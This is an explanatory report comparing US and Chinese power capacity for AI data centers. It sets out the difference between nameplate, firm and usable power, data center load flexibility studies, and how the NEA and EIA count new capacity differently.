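# Nameplate and Usable Power in Comparing US and Chinese Capacity for AI Compute

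## The headline comparison and the units needed to read it

Data centers that train and run large AI models need a lot of electricity, so people often compare the AI prospects of the United States and China by their power supply. They usually cite generating capacity, the maximum output of a country's power plants in gigawatts (GW), and especially the capacity added each year, which is far higher in China. But most plants run below capacity much of the time, other customers want the same power, and some of that power cannot reach a data center. The gap in capacity built can therefore differ a lot from the gap in electricity that AI companies can use.

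A much-quoted version of the comparison comes from OpenAI. On October 27, 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that China "added 429 GW of new power capacity" in 2024, while the US "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%" (Lehane, 2025). Lehane called the difference an "electron gap", and OpenAI's public summary from the same day, *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), described electrons as "the new oil." Lehane asked for a US target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, about twice what the country was building, and said this would cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and still leave enough for AI.

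Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had drawn much the same contrast three months earlier. Its *Build AI in America* (2025) put China's new capacity in 2024 at over 400 GW and the United States' at roughly one-tenth as much. OpenAI's ratio was closer to one-eighth, probably in part because Anthropic left storage out of the American count. Lehane gave no source for the 51 GW. Renewables Now reported an early official count of 48.6 GW.

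The gap widened in 2025, when China added 543 GW of generating capacity, according to National Energy Administration (NEA) figures in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) put American additions at 53 GW in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). That was the most in any year since 2002, but China added about ten times as much. The investment firm Apollo used the same ratio in a newsletter titled *China's Power Buildout Is Leaving the US Behind*.

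The ratio for 2026 will probably be lower. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported 3,890 GW of total capacity at the end of 2025 in *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) and 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026 in *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The difference is about 270 GW in ten months. Chinese developers finish many projects in the last weeks of the year, so scaling that evenly to twelve months would give too low a figure. The October total was 10.9% above the total a year before, which implies that China added about 140 GW in November and December 2025 alone. A similar rush this year would bring 2026 to about 410 GW. American developers planned 86 GW for 2026, but plans slip. The EIA expected 63 GW for 2025, and developers added 53 GW. A rough estimate of the 2026 ratio is therefore between five and six to one.

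Longer forecasts differ even more. The research firm BloombergNEF projects that China will add more than 3,400 GW over five years, almost six times as much as the United States. The Chinese government aims to add 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), published in The Straits Times.

### What people use the comparison to argue

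Both companies were arguing for changes in American policy. Lehane wanted tax credits for factories that make grid equipment, quicker approval of power lines and plants, and training for electricians and other tradespeople. Anthropic wanted faster permits, federal land for data centers, new transmission lines and quicker connections to the grid. It estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and that training a single leading model could by then require a 5 GW data center. It cited China, where construction permits typically take three to six months, mostly as proof that a large country can build quickly, but added that the United States should not copy the Chinese system.

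Others use the same numbers to predict who will win the AI race. "The limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power," Elon Musk said in January 2026, adding that chip production would soon exceed the power available to turn the chips on, except in China. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, described AI as a cake with energy as its bottom layer and said that "China has twice the amount of energy we have as a nation." Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* reports that Huang had gone further in November 2025, saying that China was going to win the race. A shortage of power at American data centers is enough to justify faster permits in Virginia, but the prediction that China will pull ahead in AI holds only if its extra capacity becomes extra computing, which takes chips as well as electricity.

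Much of the comparison is right. China builds far more generating capacity than the United States, and since 2021 it has added more than the United States has in its entire history. It also leads in electricity generated, with 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, which Yew and Wen put at 2.4 times the American total. That lead is much smaller than ten to one because the ten-to-one ratio covers only one year's construction, while the 2.4-to-one ratio covers the output of all plants, and a data center can draw on old plants as well as new ones. The ratios also compare different quantities, since capacity is measured in kilowatts and output in kilowatt-hours.

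### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A watt measures power, the rate at which electricity flows. A watt-hour measures energy, the amount that flows over a period. The EIA gives the example of a generator with a capacity of 1 megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) in *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?* The generator produces 1 megawatt-hour if it runs at full output for one hour, and half a megawatt-hour if it runs at half output. One gigawatt delivered in every hour of a year is an average gigawatt. A year has 8,760 hours, so an average gigawatt comes to 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year. This unit puts yearly energy on the same scale as capacity. China's 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours are 10,600 TWh, or about 1,210 average gigawatts.

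OpenAI mixed up the two kinds of unit in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper from the month before Lehane's letter. Citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), the paper said that China's 429 GW represented more than half of all global electricity growth in 2024. In *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, the IEA had reported that China accounted for more than half of the growth in electricity demand, meaning the terawatt-hours that customers used. Both facts are correct, but 429 GW is a measure of capacity and can't be a share of growth in terawatt-hours. The meaning of the 12% also changed. The September paper gave it as the American share of global electricity growth, while the October letter placed it after the 51 GW, which happens to be 12% of 429 GW.

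Other organizations have made mistakes with units, as OpenAI did. One EIA explainer describes the watt, a unit of power, as a measure of energy. Industrial Info Resources, a trade publisher, gave American generation in 2025 as 4.43 terawatt-hours, a thousandth of the real amount.

### A solar farm, a gas plant and a data center

Correct units alone do not establish how useful a gigawatt of capacity is. A solar farm, a gas plant and a data center can serve as an example, each with a capacity of 1 GW, a round figure chosen for illustration.

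A plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum output as rated by the manufacturer. By that measure, the solar farm and the gas plant are equal, and either seems to match the data center, which we assume draws 1 GW day and night.

Over a year the data center uses 8.76 TWh. The solar farm produces nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so suppose its output averages a quarter of nameplate. It then produces 2.19 TWh, or 0.25 average gigawatts. Its capacity factor, which is its actual output divided by what it would produce at full nameplate all year, is 25%. In Chinese statistics, this is given as utilization hours, here 2,190 out of 8,760.

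If repairs and breakdowns stop the gas plant for a tenth of the year, it could produce up to 7.88 TWh. It may produce much less, because its operator runs it less when fuel is expensive or the grid has cheaper power available. A low capacity factor can therefore mean either that a plant cannot produce more, as with the solar farm, or that its operator has chosen not to run it more, as with the gas plant. If a data center needs more electricity, the operator can often run the gas plant for more hours.

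Four such solar farms would produce 8.76 TWh a year, as much as the data center uses, but they would produce nothing at ten in the evening. Planners therefore separately count firm capacity, the part of nameplate they can rely on when supply is tightest. They call firm capacity as a percentage of nameplate the capacity credit. If supply is tightest after dark, a solar farm without batteries has a firm capacity of about zero. We can assume the gas plant has a firm capacity of 0.9 GW, which allows for breakdowns.

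| | Maximum (GW) | Average over the year (GW) | Energy in the year (TWh) | At the tightest hour, after dark (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm (supply) | 1 | 0.25 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Gas plant (supply) | 1 | up to 0.9 | up to 7.88 | 0.9 |
| Data center (demand) | 1 | 1 | 8.76 | 1 |

If the data center and the two plants share a small grid of their own, peak load, the highest demand at any moment, is 1 GW. Nameplate capacity is 2 GW, which gives a reserve margin (capacity above peak load, as a percentage of peak load) of 100%. The two plants could also produce about 10 TWh a year, more than the 8.76 TWh needed. But firm capacity is only 0.9 GW, so the reserve margin on that basis is minus 10%, and the data center will lose power if the gas plant breaks down at night.

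The same measures also differ on real grids, which have many plants and varying demand. China had 4,040 GW of capacity at the end of June 2026 and met a record peak load of 1,551 GW on July 14, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026). Its average output in 2025 was 1,210 GW, as calculated above. Nearly half of the 4,040 GW is wind and solar, and planners cannot count on all of that at the peak, so the difference of about 2,500 GW between capacity and peak load overstates China's spare capacity.

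Wind and solar matter even more in the headline figures because they made up more than 430 GW of the 543 GW China added in 2025, by the NEA's count in Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). They accounted for 47.3% of the country's capacity at the end of that year but supplied 22% of its electricity over the year. About half of the 53 GW the US added was solar, and another 15 GW was batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. Anthropic's 50 GW for AI in 2028, by contrast, is demand. The US added slightly more capacity than that in 2025, but a year of additions at that pace would not come close to running those data centers around the clock.

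### From headline gigawatts to usable power

Turning a capacity figure into an estimate of what AI data centers could use takes seven corrections.

1. Put both countries on the same definitions. The American 53 GW covers only utility-scale plants and includes batteries, for example, so anyone comparing it with the Chinese figure has to check how the Chinese count treats both.
2. Convert capacity into annual energy, using capacity factors and allowing for curtailment, the wind and solar output that operators hold back because the grid cannot take it.
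3. Work out how much of the capacity is firm, since a data center wants power during the tightest hours as well as the easy ones.
4. Subtract what everyone else will use. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars have a claim on new power plants too.
5. Check that the power can reach the data center. This depends on transmission lines and on interconnection, the studies, upgrades and approvals that a large user needs before it can join the grid.
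6. Add on-site generation, the power plants that companies build at the data center itself. OpenAI is among them: Lehane's letter mentions gas and solar projects of this kind.
7. Convert megawatts into computing. Cooling and electrical losses take a share before the power reaches any chip, and some chips do much more work per megawatt than others.

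## What a data center needs from its power supply

All seven corrections lead toward "usable" power, and what counts as usable depends on the buyer. For an AI data center, power is usable if the operator can draw it at the site, from the day the chips are ready, in nearly every hour of the year. People argue most about how many hours the data center can go without full power. Operators have traditionally asked for their full supply in every hour. If they accepted cuts in some hours, the existing American grid could in theory serve tens of gigawatts more data center load.

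### Why the chips run day and night

The main reason is the price of the hardware. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that a campus OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has a capital cost of $31.2 billion and 824 MW of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company filings. According to Gimon's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* (2025), the most advanced chips can have a service life of only two to three years. An owner who writes off the whole campus over three years loses about $1.2 million of value every hour, whether or not the chips are running.

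Electricity costs far less than the hardware. With cooling and other overheads, the campus can draw about 1.2 GW, which costs $72,000 an hour at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Three years is too short a write-off period for the buildings and chillers, but even over six years the hardware costs about eight times as much as the power. An operator therefore gains little by switching off when electricity is expensive and loses a lot by waiting for power.

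Operators' contracts with cloud computing customers also set standards for uptime and response speed, with financial penalties for missing them, as Norris, Profeta and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, by Varun Sivaram, describes the usual standard as nearly 100% uptime. A 99.99% standard, for example, allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

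Training a model is easier to interrupt, because the software saves its progress and engineers can restart from the last save. Inference, the work of answering users, can't be delayed in the same way. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that inference uses about 60% of a model's yearly electricity and training about 30%.

### How the load moves over seconds and over a day

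During training, many chips compute in step and then pause together to exchange results, so their power use jumps and drops together. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of Nvidia H100 GPUs, the main processors in many AI data centers, ten times a second. Servers with 64 of these GPUs swung between roughly 12 and 48 kilowatts while training an image generator. Gimon reports swings of hundreds of megawatts at large sites. Some grid operators limit how fast large users can change their draw. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW a minute in Denmark. A training campus on such a grid needs batteries or other buffers to smooth its load.

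Inference servers have bursts too, but at different times from one another, so the bursts partly even out across a site. Vercellino and colleagues cite measurements in which training clusters peaked within about 3% of their power rating, while inference clusters stayed about 21% below theirs.

The load varies little over a day. The best public evidence comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which released hourly records of 155,410 GPUs used for both training and inference over 185 days. The records contain no meter readings, so Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the fleet's power use from them. By this estimate, the fleet drew about 56 MW on average, and its draw varied by only about 6% within a day. Its load factor, average demand divided by peak demand, was 82%. That figure understates how steady the load was, because the fleet's demand grew by 39% over the period, which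 raised the peak relative to the average. American grids as a whole have load factors of around 53%, according to Norris and colleagues.

Planning models use similar assumptions. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) models a site with a nominal 100 MW of computing equipment and 20 MW of overhead. It uses one nearly flat profile with a load factor of 95% and another with a daily cycle and a load factor of 85%. The average draw in both is about 84 MW, or 70% of the nominal 120 MW. The load factors are higher than 70% because they compare average draw with the highest draw the site reaches, which at many sites is below the rating.

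### The nameplate problem on the demand side

A data center's advertised gigawatts, like a power plant's, are a maximum. Operators typically contract with utilities for the most their equipment could theoretically draw, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). The equipment usually draws less. In one test that Vercellino and colleagues cite, an H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4. Designers also leave a margin for contingencies. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) assumes that large sites average 58% of their capacity in a scenario for conventional servers and 70% in one weighted toward AI. At 70%, a campus rated at 1 GW would use 6.1 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at full capacity.

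Meter data from Texas give much lower figures. In February 2025, the data centers already operating on the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state, had approval for 2,805 MW but had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, according to Butler (2025), in *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues found that 54 sites drew an average of 20% of their approved connection over the first 1,000 days, rising to 30% by day 2,000. These figures are poor guides to an AI campus, though. The 54 sites include cryptocurrency mines, some of which shut down when power is scarce, and buildings that rent space to tenants and may take years to fill. A company with billions of dollars of chips on order will fill its halls faster.

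ERCOT uses this experience to discount power requests in its planning. If a developer has no signed contract and the local utility vouches for the project only with an officer's letter, ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) multiplies the request by 55.4%, the share of such load that had come into service, and then by 49.8%, the share of requested power that data centers had used. A 100 MW request therefore counts as 27.6 MW.

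The discounts matter because the requests are enormous. It helps to keep four quantities apart: announced power, which a developer says it will need; contracted power, which a utility has agreed to supply; connected power, which the site's lines and substations can deliver today; and drawn power, which a meter records. ERCOT (2026) reported these amounts for large users of all kinds in April 2026:

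| Stage of the request | GW |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted yet | 321 |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 |

Only about 1% of the total, 5.9 GW, was operating. That figure overstates how much the projects drew at any one time, because ERCOT's May overview (2026) counts each project at its highest draw to date, and they did not all peak at once. Data centers made up about 89% of the load seeking connection in ERCOT's May 2026 count.

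Forecasts that rely on what developers tell their utilities can be badly wrong. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave a preliminary peak load of 368 GW for 2032. ERCOT acknowledged that few stakeholders considered this figure credible. In June the state regulator told ERCOT to base the forecast on a stricter list of projects.

Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, shows how widely expected, planned and operating power can differ for one buyer. In early 2025 Sivaram expected it to need 15 to 25 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven American sites in April 2026, with plans for more than 9 GW by 2029. Only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI had first estimated 0.6 GW there, but halved the figure after Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power and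 converted it to 0.3 GW for the whole facility. Some plans are also stated as IT power. The developer of the site in Shackelford County, Texas, advertises 1.4 GW of IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW for the whole facility.

Abilene has grown quickly since then. In September Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. By November 1 Epoch AI estimated that all eight were operating, though it inferred the last two from the pace of construction. That makes about 1.2 GW including overheads, four times the April figure and roughly an eighth of the Stargate plan. If the campus averages 70% of its rating, it draws about 0.84 GW. Most of the other sites are due to be finished at the end of 2028, but plans change. OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took 900 MW next door. Someone adding up both companies' announcements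 could easily count that power twice.

### Does every megawatt have to be firm?

CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that grid planners have usually assumed a large customer will draw its full demand when the grid is at its peak. On that assumption, 1 GW of new data centers needs 1 GW of new firm capacity plus a reserve. But grids peak for only a few hours a year. A data center that cut its draw in those hours could run on existing plants for the rest of the year.

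Norris and colleagues, at Duke University, estimated how much load would fit on these terms. They took nine years of hourly demand, from 2016 to 2024, for 22 grid areas that cover 95% of the American peak. In each area they treated the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load and calculated the cut it would have to make in every hour:

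cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal record, or zero if that is negative

If record demand is 100 GW and existing demand in a given hour is 97 GW, a new load of 10 GW must cut its use by 7 GW in that hour. Norris and colleagues added up these cuts for each year, divided the total by what the new load would have used without them, and averaged the results over nine years. They then searched for the load sizes at which this average was 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%.

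| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load that fits (GW) | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 |

The average cut removes about a quarter of the load, and in 88% of the affected hours at least half of the load keeps running. The 98 GW in the second row is almost twice the nameplate capacity that the United States added in 2025. Because this demand is steady, it would use about 860 TWh a year, which existing plants would have to produce by running for more hours.

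The study leaves out transmission, limits on how fast plants can start and change output, and the growth of other demand. These omissions tend to raise its estimate, while leaving out the reserves that planners keep above the record peak tends to lower it. Norris and colleagues call the result a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the load that the grid could connect. Advocates have been less careful; Sivaram, for example, wrote that roughly 100 GW could connect in the near term with no new supply or delivery infrastructure.

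In November 2026, EPRI researchers Johnson, Blanford and Bistline ran a tougher test in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*. They held American power plants and storage at 2024 levels in a 16-region model and let the model place new load wherever it caused the least trouble. The model added 50 GW while cutting less than 0.1% of the new load's energy, with cuts in no more than 20 hours a year in any region. But in 14 of the 16 regions, the new load had to be cut by more than 90% in at least one hour.

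This fits with the Duke results better than it seems to. The Duke formula allows no new load in the hour when existing demand sets the record, so all of the new load has to be shut off in that hour. An average cut of a quarter can include a few hours of complete shutdown, and an operator has to be ready for those.

Location is a bigger problem. EPRI expects about 49 GW of new data center peak load between 2024 and 2030. If developers build it where they have announced it, about 13 GW will go to the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, compared with less than 4 GW under the model's placement. With no new plants, data centers in that region would face cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Johnson and colleagues include power lines between regions but not within them, and describe their figures as upper bounds. The AI Energy Management Alliance, an industry group that includes Google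 and Nvidia, claims that 100 GW is available on the existing grid. Johnson and colleagues put that at about twice what their idealized cases support.

### What operators have shown they can do

Demonstrations so far have been small. In one trial Li describes, a 256-GPU cluster cut its power use by about a quarter for three hours. That would cover an average cut in the Duke study but fall well short of what EPRI's worst hours would require. According to CSIS, the data center company Verrus, working with a federal laboratory, has demonstrated fast cuts in power use and a switch to island operation on a 70 MW testbed.

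Li also calculated that Alibaba could have cut its power use at once by an average of 3.55 MW, about 6% of the fleet's draw, by stopping jobs it already labeled low priority. A one-hour cut of 2.5 MW was available 95% of the time, as was a full-day cut of a little under 2 MW. These estimates are conservative, because high-priority training and batch work used far more power and some of it could probably pause for a good enough reason. Still, they suggest that rescheduling alone won't provide cuts of 90%. Operators would need batteries or generators for the rest, and Johnson and colleagues point out that these would sit idle nearly all year and come from the same strained supply chains as other power equipment.

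Some grid rules now accommodate flexible customers. In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which sets reliability requirements for large loads. In October 2025, the US Department of Energy sent federal regulators a proposal on connecting such loads. The Nicholas Institute, the Duke center behind the flexibility study, wants the rules to recognize customers' commitments to stop drawing power when the grid operator tells them to, on terms agreed in advance. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, published a plan called Connect and Manage in January 2026. Song and colleagues describe it as a way for large users without their own power plants to connect before grid upgrades are complete. Ireland went further in December 2025 and began requiring new data centers above a modest size to bring generation on site or nearby.

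An operator willing to cut its load may still not get a connection. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) observes that *Rethinking Load Growth* and similar studies assess how much load fits under present peaks, but not where on the network the flexibility is needed. A campus behind an overloaded substation may have to wait even if it cuts its load at the regional peak. Planners also won't give credit for cuts they can't verify, according to CSIS. The company that applies for the connection is often not the one that will run the chips. Gimon notes that developers may avoid promising flexibility because it could put off buyers, though he thinks the insistence on firm supply has gone too far.

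Several advocates of flexibility have a commercial interest in it. Sivaram runs Emerald AI, which sells software for controlling data centers' power use, and the CSIS article is by an adviser to the company. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports that Norris has since joined Google. These ties are a reason to prefer the EPRI figures where the two disagree, though they don't make the advocates' arithmetic wrong.

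### What a 1 GW campus gives up

A campus that draws a steady 1 GW uses 8,760 GWh a year. If it agrees to halve its draw for 100 hours a year, it gives up 0.5 GW × 100 hours = 50 GWh, or 0.57% of its energy. This is close to the 0.5% row of the Duke table, but the campus makes deeper cuts in fewer hours.

At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, such a campus would cost about $26 billion. Spread over three years, that is just under $1 million an hour, so losing the equivalent of 50 full hours a year wastes about $50 million of hardware annually. The loss would be a little higher if the operator stopped jobs but left the chips on, since an idle H100 still draws about a tenth of its maximum power. Lost sales could also exceed the cost of the hardware.

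If the agreement gets the campus connected a year sooner, the operator gains 8,760 hours of computing and loses 50 hours a year to cuts. The cuts would take about 175 years to cancel out the gain. Because the comparison is in hours, it doesn't depend on the price of chips. The high cost of idle chips is a much stronger reason to avoid waiting for a connection than to refuse cuts.

The harder condition to meet is how deep the cuts must be. In most of EPRI's regions, a campus that could only halve its power use would still draw too much in the worst hour. To keep half its chips running through that hour, it would need about 500 MW of its own generators or batteries.

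## Putting Chinese and American capacity figures on the same basis

An estimate of how many such campuses each country could power has to start from the power plants each has built, which the two governments count differently. China's figure of 543 GW for 2025 comes from the NEA, which plans and regulates the energy sector, and the US figure of 53 GW comes from the EIA, the statistics office of the US Department of Energy. The counting methods differ on at least three of the five points below.

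| | NEA, 543 GW | EIA, 53 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Rooftop and other small solar | Included | Left out, estimated separately |
| Batteries | Left out | Included |
| Retired plants | Make almost no difference | Not subtracted |
| Solar rating | Not stated | AC |
| Smallest plant counted | No minimum | 1 MW |

### What each agency counts

The NEA counts distributed solar, meaning panels on roofs and other small sites close to the people who use the power. The EIA's 53 GW includes only utility-scale plants, which have at least 1 MW at one site. Half a megawatt of panels on a factory roof would therefore count toward the Chinese total but not the American one. According to *China energy and emissions trends* (2026), by the research group Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), the leading provinces for new solar are Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Guangdong, and most of the new solar in the last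 two is distributed. The EIA estimates smaller systems separately, and by that estimate they grew by 6.3 GW in 2025, as reported in GreenTech Lead's *US Renewable Energy Hits 26% of Electricity in 2025* (2026).

China does use a size threshold in other statistics. Lianhe Ratings' *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), a credit agency's review of the power industry, gives total capacity for plants of every size but utilization hours only for plants of 6 MW and above. Multiplying the two applies the utilization hours of larger plants to many rooftop solar installations. Chinese generation data can mislead in a similar way. CREA found that large-scale generation grew by 2.2% in 2025 while demand grew by 5%, and attributed most of the gap to wind and solar sites that the industrial statistics miss.

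Batteries make the biggest difference to the American total. The Tehuacana Creek project in Texas, due to open in 2026, will have 837 MW of solar panels and 418 MW of batteries. The EIA will count it as 1,255 MW, but the Chinese method would count only the solar panels.

The 2025 figures confirm that the NEA leaves batteries out of its total. Solar, wind, coal and gas made up about 527 GW of the 543 GW added, by the figures in AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). That leaves only 16 GW for everything else, but China added 66.4 GW of batteries that year, according to CREA and Global Energy Monitor. The total does include some storage, because Chinese statistics count pumped hydro, which stores energy by pumping water uphill, as hydropower. China added 7.3 GW of pumped hydro in 2025.

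Retirements hardly change the Chinese figure. *中国电力生产行业展望* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another credit agency's review, puts China's capacity at 3,891 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1%, or about 540 GW, from a year earlier. Closures and corrections therefore removed about 3 GW at most.

Retirements matter more in the United States, where the EIA reports them separately from additions. EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025) listed 8.7 GW that owners planned to close during 2025, but they had closed only 2 GW of it by the middle of the year. Retirements will probably be larger in 2026. Developers plan 6.3 GW of new gas plants, yet GreenTech Lead reports that the EIA expects total gas, coal and oil capacity to fall by 4.2 GW, which implies more than 10 GW of closures.

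Solar capacity is harder to compare because a farm can be rated in two ways. Panels produce direct current (DC), and inverters convert it into the alternating current (AC) that the grid carries. Developers usually install more panels than the inverters can handle at full sun, because full sun is rare. A farm with 125 MW of panels and 100 MW of inverters is therefore rated at 125 MW in DC and 100 MW in AC. The EIA uses AC ratings. The NEA's solar figure for 2025, 315.07 GW in PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026), isn't labeled as AC or DC. If it is wholly or partly a DC figure, it overstates Chinese solar capacity relative to American capacity.

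### Why China has two totals for 2025

Many articles say China added 550 GW in 2025, a figure from the China Electricity Council (CEC), the association of Chinese power companies. The CEC rounds its total to the nearest 10 GW, so the unrounded figure could be as low as 545 GW. Rounding can therefore explain at most 5 GW of the 7 GW gap between the CEC's total and the 543 GW figure.

Batteries are not the reason either, because the CEC's annual report for 2025 lists 62 GW of new storage separately from the 550 GW. Zhitong Finance published a machine translation of the report in English as *China Telecommunication Union* (2026), which gets the council's name wrong.

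The most likely explanation is that the CEC compiles its own statistics. A note in the annual report cites the council's own annual data for nearly everything except generation. *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026) gives the CEC's count of new wind and solar as 440 GW, which is also slightly above the NEA's 434 GW. The CEC's figure for total additions seems to have been higher the year before as well. It puts 2025 additions 26.2% above those in 2024, which implies about 436 GW for 2024, compared with the 429 GW in Lehane's letter. A small gap in the same direction two years running suggests a difference in coverage or cut-off dates. The gap is too small to affect a comparison with the United States, but a breakdown from one body won't add up to the other's total.

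### What the two countries built

Some figures in this breakdown of 2025 additions were calculated by subtraction or from growth rates, so they are accurate to within a gigawatt or two.

| Source | China (GW) | United States (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, utility-scale | 315, all sizes | 27.2 |
| Solar, small-scale | in the line above | 6.3, not in the 53 |
| Wind | 119 | about 6 |
| Coal, gas and other thermal | about 93 | about 5, mostly gas |
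| Hydro | about 13 | close to 0 |
| Nuclear | 1.5 by November | 0 |
| Batteries | 62 to 66, not in the 543 | 15 |

Most of the new Chinese thermal capacity was coal. CREA and Global Energy Monitor counted 78 GW of new coal capacity, which leaves about 15 GW of other thermal capacity, mainly gas. The hydro figure comes from Sheng and colleagues, who report that capacity grew 2.9% to 448 GW. More than half of that growth was pumped hydro.

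Most of China's new capacity is solar, which generates little electricity per gigawatt. Without wind and solar, China still added about 109 GW, twice the American total from all sources. The United States added about 5 GW of comparable plants, so China's lead on this count is around twenty to one. The closest American parallel is 2002, when developers added 58 GW, including 57 GW of gas, according to the EIA. China's new thermal capacity in 2025 was more than 1.5 times that.

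Most of China's year-end rush came in December. CREA's breakdown for January to November adds up to about 446 GW, which leaves about 97 GW for December. About 37 GW of that was wind, almost a third of the year's wind total.

### The ratio after the adjustments

The simplest way to put the two totals on the same basis is to change the American one to fit the Chinese definition. That means taking out the 15 GW of batteries and adding the 6.3 GW of small-scale solar:

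53 − 15 + 6.3 = 44.3 GW

| Basis | China (GW) | United States (GW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | 543 | 53 | 10.2 |
| Without American batteries | 543 | 38 | 14.3 |
| Without batteries, with small solar | 543 | 44.3 | 12.3 |
| With batteries and small solar in both | 609 | 59.3 | 10.3 |

This correction widens China's lead from about ten to one to about twelve to one. Removing batteries without accounting for small solar would overstate the lead at fourteen to one.

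The last row adds CREA and Global Energy Monitor's 66.4 GW of batteries to the Chinese total instead, and the ratio returns to about ten. China's lead in batteries, a little over four to one for 2025, is much smaller than its lead in power plants. Ten to one is therefore defensible for capacity of all kinds, including storage, but twelve to one is better for plants that generate electricity.

The unsettled points could raise or lower the ratio of Chinese to American additions. If all of China's solar figure is a DC rating and the farms have 1.25 times as much panel capacity as inverter capacity (an assumed value), the 315 GW becomes 252 GW, the Chinese total falls to 480 GW, and the ratio drops to just under eleven. Subtracting retirements raises the ratio. If American owners closed all 8.7 GW they had planned to, the net American addition was 35.6 GW, and China's net growth of 540 GW was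 fifteen times as much. Taking pumped hydro out of the Chinese figure leaves the ratio at about twelve.

### Plans and completed plants

American capacity figures are often plans. The EIA asks developers when they expect to finish their projects and adds up the capacity. In August 2025, developers planned to complete 64 GW over the full year, of which the EIA counted about 23 GW as finished in the first half. They completed about 30 GW of the remaining 41 GW in the second half, or nearly three-quarters. Solar fell short by a similar proportion, with 15 GW completed of the 21 GW planned for the second half.

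A project that isn't finished by the end of December usually opens a few months later, so some of the shortfall will count toward the next year's total. That probably helps explain the size of the 86 GW plan for 2026, which includes 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. If developers complete the same share as in 2025, about 83%, they will add 71 GW.

Solar was far ahead among the plants that had opened by August 2026, with batteries second, according to *So Much Solar* (Gearino, 2026). American batteries reached 55.7 GW at the end of September (Joule Post, *US Battery Storage Capacity Reaches 55.7 GW After 18.2 GW Added*, 2026). GreenTech Lead's figures imply about 42.8 GW at the end of 2025, so developers completed about 13 GW in nine months. To add the 24 GW planned for 2026, they would need another 11 GW in the last quarter, about twice what they added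 in the last quarter of 2025. They have scheduled 6 GW for December alone, and some of that will probably slip into 2027.

China's 270 GW of growth through October 2026 depended less on solar. Xinhua reported 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind at the end of that month. Solar had grown by about 128 GW and wind by about 70 GW since the end of 2025, which leaves roughly 70 GW for coal, gas, hydro and nuclear. China had added 275 GW of solar in the first eleven months of 2025, so solar accounts for most of the slowdown.

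One reason is a change in how solar farms earn money. Farms completed before June 2025 kept a price tied to the price of coal power, while later ones must bid for a supported price. In Shandong province, bidding set the price for new solar at 0.225 yuan per kilowatt-hour, 43% less than older farms receive, according to Sheng and colleagues. They expected wind and solar to grow more slowly as a result.

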